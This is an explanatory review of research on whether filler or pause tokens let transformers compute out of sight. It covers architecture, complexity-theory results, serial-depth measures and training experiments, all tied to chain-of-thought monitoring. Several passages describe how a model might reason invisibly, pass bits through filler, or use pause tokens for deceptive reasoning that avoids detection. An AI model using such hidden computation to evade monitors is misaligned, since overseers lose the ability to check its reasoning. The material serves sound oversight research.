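# Whether text in a prompt can give a language model hidden room to compute

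## What a transformer does with each token of a prompt

A large language model answers a question by converting the text of a prompt into vectors (long lists of numbers) and passing them through a fixed stack of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which runs every token (piece of text) in the prompt through every layer, including tokens irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant text might therefore give a model extra room to work out its answer, and that work would not be visible in the output.

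In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 answer mostly easy competition maths problems immediately, with no written working. It got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they can't have contained hints. Either the network did useful computation at those positions, or the numbers changed its behaviour in some other way. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer handles a prompt.

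### Tokens, layers and attention

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (A count from 1 to 300 can take more than 300 tokens, because some models use tokens for the spaces.) The model looks up a starting vector for each token, then keeps one running vector per position in the text. Researchers at Anthropic call this vector the residual stream (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2021). Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in.

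A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. Every position produces three smaller vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer scores one position's query against the keys at other positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that position's running vector. The MLP then transforms each position's vector separately.

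In these models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. If x(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, then x(i, l) depends only on x(1, l−1), x(2, l−1), ..., x(i, l−1). Information therefore moves up one layer at a time, either at the same position or to a later one, and can't move to an earlier position or a lower layer.

This rule lets a model process a whole prompt in parallel. All the tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can compute layer 1 for every position together, then layer 2, and so on to the top layer. Engineers call this phase prefill. Generating text is slower because each new token has to wait for the one before. The model uses the top layer's output at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and that token becomes the input at a new position. The textbook *Foundations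 of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this second phase decoding.

The two phases share a store of intermediate results, the KV cache. Later tokens can't alter the keys and values at earlier positions, so the model computes these once and stores them for use at later positions. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how operators manage these caches, describes a 70-billion-parameter model that stores about 320 KiB per token. At that rate, 100 dots would add about 31 MiB to the cache. Apart from shifting the position of the text after it, a dot can affect the answer only through its stored keys and values.

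### A 20-token question and 100 dots

Suppose a model with 60 layers must answer a 20-token question immediately. It runs 20 positions through 60 layers, which makes 1,200 layer computations, and the answer comes from the last layer at position 20. Adding 100 dots after the question raises the count to 120 × 60 = 7,200, six times as many. Attention grows faster, because each position can read from itself and all earlier positions. The number of pairs a single layer can connect rises from 210 to 7,260.

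The dots add width, meaning that more computations can run side by side, but they don't add serial depth, the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Each step on a route from the question to the answer moves up one layer, whether or not it also crosses to a later position, so the route reaches the top after 60 steps. For example, a route might go from the question to dot 3, then to dot 40, then to the answer, moving up a layer with each hop.

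Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure serial depth more finely, in single additions and multiplications. By this measure, extra tokens do add a little depth, because a sum over more positions takes more rounds of pairwise addition. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens. Going from 20 tokens to 120 raises the bound of roughly 11,400 steps by about 52, or less than 0.5%.

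The figure of 60 also assumes that each token passes through the layers once. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a blog post by draganover (2026), cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built this way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example, two loops would turn 60 into 120, but the dots would still add nothing to that number.

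How much the extra positions can help depends on the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tests models on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can do both in the same layers at different positions, and only the addition has to wait. The paper also uses chains of equations, such as this shortened example: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model needs 51 to get 81, and 81 to get 164, so it must do these steps in order however many extra positions it has.

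A chain that short fits easily into 60 layers. The limit on depth rules out long chains, but the extra positions that filler provides might still help with short ones, since a model may fail a three-step problem for reasons other than running out of layers. Greenblatt regards maths problems as especially serial, yet results on his maths problems still improved with filler.

### What changes when the model writes its own text

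A chain of thought, or CoT, is reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers. A test like Greenblatt's, where the model has to answer immediately, is a no-CoT test. Suppose the model in the example writes 100 tokens of reasoning where the 100 dots were. The total work is the same, but each written token comes out of the last of the 60 layers and goes back into the first, so the next pass starts from a result that took all 60 layers to compute. By the time the answer appears, the model has made 101 passes, one after another.

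| Text after the 20-token question | Positions | Layer computations | Longest chain, in layers | Longest stretch without a readable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,200 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 supplied dots | 120 | 7,200 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 tokens of written reasoning | 120 | 7,200 | 6,060 | 60 |

A dot in the prompt does not provide such a restart. The network still computes a prediction at the top of the position before the dot, but the software ignores it because the prompt already fixes the next token, so nothing passes from the top of the stack to the bottom.

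When the model writes the dots itself, each dot is fed back in as input but carries almost no information. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits, while a token that is always a dot carries none. The model could in principle pass on a few bits by varying the number or type of its filler tokens, but the filler would then differ from question to question, and an observer could look for the pattern.

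Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base a safety argument on this feature of the architecture. Written text is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through text at some point, where a person can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between two points that a person could read, which is shown in the last column of the table. The measure is useful only if people can understand the tokens, and Korbak and colleagues grant that a model might come to use words in ways no reader could decode. They think the habits that models pick up from human text make this unlikely in current systems.

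### Why the text has to come after the question

The 100 dots are nearly useless at the front of the prompt, before the question. The vector at each dot depends only on the text up to that dot, so it is the same whatever the question is and can't contain any work on it. If the dots come after the question, the vector at each one can draw on all 20 of the question's tokens and on what the model computed at earlier dots in lower layers.

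Brauer and colleagues found this pattern. On their tasks, filler improved accuracy only when it came between the question and the answer.

Text at the front of a prompt can help in other ways, though none of them involves computation on the particular question. Instructions and solved examples (few-shot examples) show the model what kind of problem is coming, and positions after them could hold preparation that would suit any problem of that kind. Early text can also change the style of the model's answer.

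Under the causal rule, the model at token 12 can already work on whatever the first 12 tokens contain. If a question gives its key facts in the opening sentence and follows them with a paragraph about formatting, that paragraph can in effect serve as filler, because the model can keep working on the facts there.

### When neutral text would be a covert compute budget

Text in a prompt gives a model hidden room to compute if it meets three conditions. The text must look irrelevant to how the model reaches its answer. The model must use the text's positions for work on the task. And a person who reads the whole prompt and output must be unable to tell that this work took place, or what it was. Nobody has to plan any of this, and a user who pastes a long legal notice below a question may provide the room by accident.

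Neutrality is the easiest condition to arrange in an experiment. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) uses one fixed sequence for every question, so the sequence carries no information about any particular problem. Researchers call such tokens filler tokens. Neutrality is harder to judge in real prompts, because a disclaimer or a retrieved web page has a meaning, and a reader can be wrong about whether that meaning bears on the answer.

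It is much harder to show that the model uses the text to compute, because accuracy can rise for other reasons. Baherwani and colleagues note that inserted tokens also change positions and attention patterns, and may act as cues about procedure, so they don't attribute the whole gain to extra computation. For example, a row of dots could raise a model's score just by making it more likely to follow the requested answer format, without helping it do any arithmetic.

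Whether the work is hidden depends on what the observer can inspect. Someone who sees only the text can count the dots and multiply by the number of layers, but can't tell how the model used those positions, or whether it used them at all. Someone with access to the vectors inside the network can learn a good deal more. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from the filler positions of two large models.

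### What this means for people who read chains of thought

Developers already depend on reading what models write. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, call the readability of chains of thought an important part of the company's safety strategy. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, recognized early on that filler could weaken this kind of oversight. The common methods for training and testing models judge them by their output tokens, and a row of dots doesn't show what reasoning happened across it.

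Filler also complicates measurements meant to warn that a model will be hard to monitor. Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use no-CoT ability as a rough proxy for this difficulty in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and find that better pretraining raises that ability. If 300 counting numbers can raise a no-CoT score by six points, then a test on bare questions may understate what the same model can do without a chain of thought when the prompt is long and cluttered.

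Filler text in a prompt lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but adds almost no serial depth, so the argument that long serial reasoning has to appear in text still holds. That argument applies only to harms that need long serial reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question and expect that some dangerous actions will take little reasoning.

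## What theory says extra tokens can and cannot add

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with input size. It measures the total work a problem takes separately from the number of steps that must happen in order, so it is well suited to the question about filler. Theorists usually call filler tokens padding or pause tokens, and their results describe fairly exactly what such tokens could do for a transformer in the best case.

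### Circuits of fixed depth

The theory compares a transformer to a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into a yes or a no. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Inputs of different lengths need different circuits, and the theory tracks how size and depth grow with the input length n.

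TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve at constant depth and polynomial size. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, however many inputs it has. Constant depth means the circuit has the same number of levels for 10 input bits as for 10 million. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits, n, such as n² or n³.

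Problems in TC0 can look more sequential than they are. One example is parity, or whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. A person would read from left to right and keep a running tally, which takes n steps. A circuit can compute it in two levels, using gates that fire when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. At the first level, gate 1 fires if the string has at least one 1, gate 2 if it has at least two, and so on up to gate n. The second level adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. The result is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Circuits in the weaker class AC0, which have constant depth and polynomial size but no majority or counting gates, can't compute parity.

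A transformer that answers immediately fits inside TC0 because it has a fixed number of layers, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do the multiplications, exponentials, divisions and sums over positions in each layer. This holds as long as the model stores its numbers with about log n bits. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023. Pfau and colleagues point out that the argument still works with filler added. Suppose a circuit needs n³ gates to imitate a transformer on n tokens, and padding stretches the input to n² tokens. The circuit now needs n⁶ gates, which is still polynomial in n, and its depth hasn't changed.

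A chain of thought escapes this limit because each written token starts a new pass through the layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites earlier proofs that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that written reasoning can solve problems that filler can't therefore depends on P being larger than TC0, which computer scientists generally believe but nobody has proved.

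### Twelve numbers and 220 triples

Pfau and colleagues built a version of the 3SUM problem to show where filler ought to help. 3SUM asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. In their version, each item is a short row of digits, and the digits are added column by column, keeping only the last digit of each sum. One example has the items A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. Adding B, C and D gives 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. Both sums end in zero, so the answer is yes.

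A list of 12 items contains 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples, and each can be checked independently. A transformer could therefore use 220 dots, one for each triple. At each dot, attention fetches the three items and the network records whether they sum to zero. The final position then reads all 220 results at once and outputs yes if any triple sums to zero. A list of 1,200 items would need about 287 million dots but no more layers.

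The scheme that Pfau and colleagues describe uses fewer positions, one for each pair of items, or 66 for a list of 12. One layer adds the two items in each pair, and the next searches the whole list for a third item that would complete the sum. In the example, the position for C and D holds 90, and the search finds B = 10.

Without filler, the model has too few positions for these checks once the list gets long. A layer of attention connects pairs of positions, so n positions allow roughly n² comparisons, while the number of triples grows like n³. Pfau and colleagues therefore infer that a transformer without filler probably can't solve long 3SUM problems in one pass, though they present this as a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

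### Composing a long list of shuffles

Suppose a model has to work out where five cups in a row end up after 1,000 shuffles listed in a prompt. Mathematicians call this composing permutations. Giving every shuffle its own dot doesn't help in the way it did for triples, because each shuffle acts on the arrangement that the previous one left. At dot 500, the model can't work out where the cups are until it has applied the first 499 shuffles.

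A shortcut is to combine neighbouring shuffles, since two in a row amount to a single shuffle whatever the starting arrangement. A model could combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, leaving 500 shuffles, then 250, and reach a single shuffle after 10 rounds. More positions let the model do the combinations within a round in parallel, but each round needs the results of the one before. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't finish this way when the list is long enough. If the standard conjectures hold, composing permutations falls outside TC0.

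A real model may not reach this limit until the list is very long. If each round took two layers, the 60-layer model from the previous section would have enough depth for 30 rounds, which is enough for about a billion shuffles. Knowing that a problem lies outside TC0 therefore barely helps predict whether a particular model can handle a list of 50.

Some problems have no known shortcut of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions over time when the results are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, even circuits whose depth grows like log n can't solve it. This matters for oversight because planning ahead is one of the abilities that worry people who monitor models.

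### Polynomial padding gives exactly TC0

Before 2025, researchers knew that transformers with filler tokens could solve only problems in TC0, but not whether they could solve all of them. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that they can. A problem is in TC0 if and only if, for some fixed k, some transformer of fixed depth solves it when n^k blank filler tokens follow an input of length n.

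Their transformer is idealized. Each attention head averages equally over only the highest-scoring positions, whereas real attention gives every position at least a little weight. The model can select part of the residual stream before normalizing it. Its attention is causal, its input starts with a special token, it has no positional encodings, and it stores numbers with about log n bits. "TC0" here means the uniform version of the class, in which one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths.

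The proof relies on a theorem from 1990 that every problem in this version of TC0 can be written as a logical sentence about positions in the input, built from "and", "or", "not", "there exists", "for all" and "for most pairs". For example, 3SUM becomes "there exist different positions x, y and z such that the items at x, y and z sum to zero". If a sentence has k variables and the input has n positions, there are n^k ways to assign positions to the variables, and Merrill and Sabharwal set aside one padding token for each. For 3SUM with 12 items, that makes 12³ = 1,728 tokens, one of which stands for x = 3, y = 7, z = 9.

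The transformer then works through the sentence from the inside out:

1. At every padding token, the early layers check that token's own triple and store a 1 if it sums to zero, or a 0 if it doesn't.
2. The next layer settles "there exists k". The token for (3, 7, 9) reads the 12 tokens that share i = 3 and j = 7 and averages their results. The average is 0 if no k works and at least 1/12 if one does, so a comparison with 1/24 decides the matter.
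3. Two further layers do the same for j and i.

A "for most" statement works the same way, with one half as the cutoff. The number of layers depends on how deeply the sentence is nested, not on the length of the input. Since a token in a causal model can't read later tokens, the full proof uses several copies of the padding, each reading the one before it, which adds tokens but not layers.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that the result holds for ordinary softmax attention as well as idealized attention, and for both wide and narrow models. Their softmax version describes a family of models, because it allows a different set of weights for each input length, provided that a simple program can generate them all. Numerical precision matters more. If the number of bits per value stays fixed as inputs get longer, a transformer with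 padding can solve only the problems in AC0, which doesn't include parity.

None of this shows that padding adds any power, because a transformer without it might in principle reach all of TC0 too. London and Kanade proved that there is a gap in the fixed-precision case. A circuit can imitate a transformer without pause tokens using at most n^k gates for one fixed k, and some problems in AC0 need more gates than that. With pause tokens, each token can stand for one gate or wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one level of gates. A large enough supply of tokens then covers everything in AC0. (This form of the proof lets the weights for different input lengths be completely unrelated. Under stricter rules, London and Kanade need more than polynomially many tokens.)

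No one has yet proved that filler adds power to transformers whose precision grows like log n, the setting where Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies. A proof would require stronger lower bounds on TC0 circuits than anyone has found. The best known bounds barely exceed n wires, while attention already makes about n² connections.

London and Kanade also proved that pause tokens can't replace layers. For any fixed number of layers, a transformer with some larger fixed number can solve problems that the shallower one can't solve even with polynomially many pause tokens. The proof covers only fixed-precision transformers, but it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

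### Padding for width, loops for depth

Looped transformers gain depth without generating extra tokens, by running their layers several times per token. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with polynomial padding and about log^d n loops, where n is the input length, such a transformer solves exactly the problems in TC^d. These are the problems solvable by polynomial-size majority circuits whose depth grows like log^d n. For n = 1,000, log n is about 10, so d = 1 means about 10 loops and d = 2 about 100.

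Graph connectivity, the question of whether a route exists between two points in a network, shows how padding and loops work together. The standard parallel method first finds all pairs of points connected by at most two links, then all pairs within four links, then eight. In a network of 1,000 points, 10 rounds cover every possible route. Each round tries every possible midpoint for every pair, which takes 1,000³, or a billion, checks. In this method, padding provides room for the billion checks and loops provide the 10 rounds, so neither can replace the other. *Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise describes padding as enlarging the workspace and recurrence as adding sequential depth.

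Merrill and Sabharwal build their theorem from graph connectivity. A transformer with padding can translate any problem in a large class called NL into a question about routes in a network, so if it can solve graph connectivity, it can solve all of NL. Solving NL problems lets it translate any problem in TC^d into a question about the output of a given circuit. A looped transformer can answer that question by evaluating the circuit level by level. With no limit on d, the method reaches a class called NC, which contains every problem that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists expect NC to be smaller than P, so a written chain of thought would still be more powerful.

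The theorem applies only when the number of loops grows with the length of the input. A model that runs its layers four times on every prompt still has constant depth, so it stays in TC0. If GPT-6 Astra is looped, as the press has reported, a fixed number of loops would multiply its depth but still leave it in TC0.

### Counting serial steps in real models

Complexity classes ignore constants, so they don't distinguish a model with 26 layers from one with 2,600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth to measure the difference. They treat the whole computation as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function, such as an activation function, to a single number. They mark some points in the circuit as interpretable, including all input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the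 longest path that doesn't pass through an interpretable point, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

Circuit size is limited because otherwise a shallow circuit could compute any function as a giant lookup table. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers measure the depth of one particular circuit and report it as an upper bound.

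For example, a neuron with four inputs takes four steps to compute. Multiplying the inputs by their weights takes one step, because the multiplications can all happen together. Adding the four products in pairs takes two more, and applying the activation function takes one.

Context length affects this count only through sums, because attention adds up contributions from all the positions it reads. Adding terms in pairs halves their number each round, so a sum over 1,000 tokens takes about 10 rounds and a sum over 1,000,000 takes about 20. In the formula for Gemma 3 27B from the previous section, going from 1,000 tokens to 1,000,000 adds about 200 steps to roughly 11,500, an increase of less than 2%. The extra steps complete the longer sums, but they don't give the model another layer in which to build on an earlier result.

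Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same measure on newer Google models in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The table combines their figures for contexts of 256,000 tokens with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3 at its maximum context length.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | by hand |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | by hand |
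| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | by hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | by hand |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 8,978 | software |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10,886 | software |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | software |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | software |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states interpretable | 23,571 | software |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not interpretable | 608,016 | software |

The hand and software figures aren't directly comparable, because the software overestimated the figures for the Gemma 3 models by about 28%. Even so, no ordinary transformer in the table exceeds about 21,000 steps.

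DiffusionGemma drafts a block of many tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. Its depth changes by a factor of 26 depending on whether those vectors count as interpretable. Engels and colleagues argue that they largely do, because cutting each vector down to its eight most likely tokens didn't lower the model's benchmark scores.

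In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues published the first version of a competing definition, which they call NLS depth. One difference is what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to whoever is measuring, and suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point in question. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Under their rule, outputs count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-understandable material, and its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or directly trained it to treat the outputs as some other kind of data. A chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during training still counts as interpretable, as they intend. DiffusionGemma's vectors don't count, even though Engels and colleagues can partly decode them.

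The other difference is that Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit values as a single gate, so several small operations can merge into one. They allow up to 10²⁶ gates in total. Under this definition, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, compared with 4,490 under the earlier one. Both figures describe the same network, so a depth figure is useful mainly for comparison with others calculated in the same way.

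For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, they give an approximate formula, with logarithms rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives 4,500 steps for 1,000 tokens and 5,100 for 1,000,000, so a prompt 1,000 times longer adds 13%. That percentage is larger than for Gemma because the formula assumes that every layer reads the whole context. In Gemma 3 1B, only four of the 26 layers do, and the rest read windows of 512 tokens.

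A high step count doesn't always mean room for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, a normalization procedure that handles 16 numbers at a time accounts for 12,200 steps. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, since the procedure has no learned parameters and couldn't carry out dangerous reasoning.

The bigger limitation for filler is that neither definition measures width. In the earlier example, adding 100 dots to a 20-token question multiplied the number of layer computations by six, but it would barely change either measure. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total number of operations in an opaque system separately. They note that a normal model already does a great deal of opaque computation in a single pass over a full context. Low opaque serial depth is therefore no evidence that filler is useless to a model.

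### Does prompt length add serial computation?

In a standard transformer, a longer prompt doesn't add serial computation, apart from a few extra rounds of addition. Anyone who claims it does is confusing tokens supplied in the prompt with tokens the model writes, each of which starts a new pass.

Extra tokens do add sequential steps in some other designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that a recurrent network's opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, because the network passes a hidden state from each token to the next. A hundred dots would give such a network about a hundred more steps in sequence.

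Some looped transformers have the same property. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) describes a model that loops up to 10 times but keeps only five slots per token in its KV cache. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, so the next token's first loop reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop and can continue from there. This chain of computation gets longer with every token, including meaningless ones. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth of such a model would grow linearly with the number of tokens. MBaert raises the possibility that Astra works this way, but OpenAI hasn't described how Astra's cache is organized.

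Width can also make up for a lack of depth, even in a standard transformer. The 1,000 shuffles take 1,000 steps one at a time, but only 10 rounds if the model has room to combine many pairs at once. In the extreme case, a problem with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible cases, so a table of all the answers would replace any amount of reasoning with one lookup. A model with filler may therefore be able to solve a problem that people solve step by step, if the problem has a shallow solution. Complexity theorists doubt that modest extra width can replace much depth in general, as Sheffield and colleagues note, but particular tasks can be exceptions.

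### What the proofs leave open about trained models

All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the link to real trained models a central challenge. When London and Kanade trained small transformers on parity with only the final answer as the training signal, none did better than chance. The models learned to use pause tokens only when training also gave them the correct intermediate values at those positions. Pfau and colleagues had similar trouble teaching models their 3SUM task.

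The theory is also a poor guide to when filler starts to help. Pfau and colleagues discuss an estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle 3SUM on lists of up to 10,000 items without filler. Their own model, with 34 million parameters, did badly on lists of 12 items without filler. Filler helped it on lists hundreds of times shorter than those for which the estimate would make filler necessary.

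The proofs also use far more padding than the experiments. For a 100-token question, n² padding is 10,000 tokens and n³ is a million. Brauer and colleagues raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, from 27.3% to 35.6% by adding a count from 1 to 50, on questions that require recalling two facts and adding them. No theorem implies that a transformer needs padding to answer such questions. The proofs make it plausible that a model could compute at empty positions, but they don't explain this kind of gain.

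London and Kanade concluded in May 2025 that the risk of models using pause tokens for deceptive reasoning was limited, partly because pause tokens help only with problems that a model can split into parallel parts. That limit still holds for standard transformers. They also expected that models wouldn't learn to use pause tokens from ordinary training data, where reasoning appears as a sequence of steps. Seven months later, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 did better on maths problems with filler, although he hadn't trained it to use filler.

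## Experiments that train models to use empty tokens

Before 2025, language models seemed unable to use filler unless their training had included it. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same on common benchmarks with and without filler, so researchers tried to train much smaller models to use it, and succeeded under special conditions. More recent attempts to train a large model to use filler have mostly failed, although some large models now benefit from it without that training.

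### Pause tokens

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a pause token to a model's vocabulary solely to delay the answer. They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. For some versions, pauses inserted at random made up about a tenth of that text. The models didn't have to predict the pauses but did have to predict the real words that followed, so useful computation at the pauses could lower their error.

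The next step was finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task. During this step, some versions had 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. The table shows the 1B model's scores in percent, using whichever number of pauses worked better.

| Benchmark | No pauses | Pauses in finetuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
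| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

Goyal and colleagues found that using pause tokens in both pretraining and finetuning raised scores on eight of nine benchmarks. Using them only in finetuning raised scores slightly on about five benchmarks and lowered them on some of the others. The one-point gain on GSM8k is barely larger than the variation between runs.

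Most of the 19.5-point gain on SQuAD depended on having pauses at test time. The models in the fourth column saw pauses only in pretraining and gained just two points, which is evidence against the explanation that pretraining with pauses simply produced a better model. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to an ordinary model's prompts gave no gain.

Pauses placed before the question also helped on SQuAD, though less, with a score of 44.0%. This is consistent with the rule that filler has to follow the question, because positions in the prompt could attend in both directions in these tests, which let a pause at the front use information from the question.

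### Why ordinary reasoning text didn't teach the skill

Pfau and colleagues used the 3SUM problem from the previous section, a task they knew extra positions could help with. They trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter Llama model on 10 million examples. On lists of six items, the model learned the task with or without filler. On lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with filler and 66% without, which they describe as near random, even though the model without filler made five times as many passes through the data.

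"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether a trained model used the dots for useful computation by freezing all of the model except its last attention layer, then retraining that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On lists easy enough to solve without dots, 2% of them were enough.

This success depended on the rest of the training data. Half the examples had dots between the list and the answer, and the other half had a written solution that gave the sum of every pair of items in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, using lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler.

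The written solutions helped because each position always has the same task. For a list of four items, the third sum is always A + D, and the model can compute it from the list without reading the first two sums. Once it has learned this, it can also compute the sum when the third token is a dot, and the final position can read the result through attention. Researchers call this kind of training dense supervision because it corrects the model at every intermediate step, not just at the answer.

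Most written reasoning doesn't have this fixed layout. Pfau and colleagues also tried a more natural solution, which adds the first digits of each triple and goes on to the second digits only if the first sum ends in zero. For the list A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, it writes out A, B and C, whose second digits fail, skips the next two triples, then writes out B, C and D, which succeed. The next triple written out depends on earlier results, so no position has a fixed task. When dots replace the text, the model can't look up those results.

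In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of ordinary chain-of-thought solutions and dots did not learn to use the dots. In the ninth, the model scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them. Training on an ordinary chain of thought may therefore teach a model to reason in text without teaching it to do the same computation over filler tokens.

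### Removing the written steps in stages

Another approach starts with written steps and gradually removes them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, did this with a version of parity. The input is 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret set of 16 of them. The model has to discover which 16 from examples. An earlier theorem shows that gradient-based training on final answers alone can't learn such tasks from a reasonable number of examples.

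The solution multiplies the 16 numbers in pairs to give eight products, then multiplies those in pairs to give four, then two, then one. Training begins with all the products written out. The next stage replaces the first eight with zeros as padding, and later stages replace the four and then the two. The error rises sharply at each change and soon falls again. By the end, a four-layer model computes one round of products per layer, in parallel across the padding, and answers every validation question correctly.

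Huang and colleagues proved that this method also works for larger versions of the task, as long as the network has one layer per round. But they assigned each round to a layer in advance and restricted which positions each position could read. Their result shows that a model can keep the skill after training removes the written steps, but not that an ordinary language model would learn the same arrangement by itself.

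*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in looped models. Training to predict the next token corrects only the states that become text, so the hidden steps between them may be hard to learn from pretraining alone. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) adds guidance by placing blocks of identical empty tokens after the question and matching each block to one step of a written solution.

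### Trained tokens that carry information

Some methods replace written reasoning with tokens that look meaningless to a person but aren't filler. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens and trained them to write up to 128 of these before answering. They call this sequence an abstract chain of thought.

The new tokens mean nothing at first, so training has to give them a use. Training starts with examples that contain a question, a written chain of thought, a row of these abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the chain of thought but the answer can't, so anything useful in the chain of thought has to reach the answer through the abstract tokens. Later training removes the chain of thought, and reinforcement learning rewards the rows of abstract tokens that lead to good answers.

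On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with this method, using an average of 144 tokens per problem. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. When trained with reinforcement learning but without the earlier stages, the model scored 82.0%, slightly below the original model's 82.4%.

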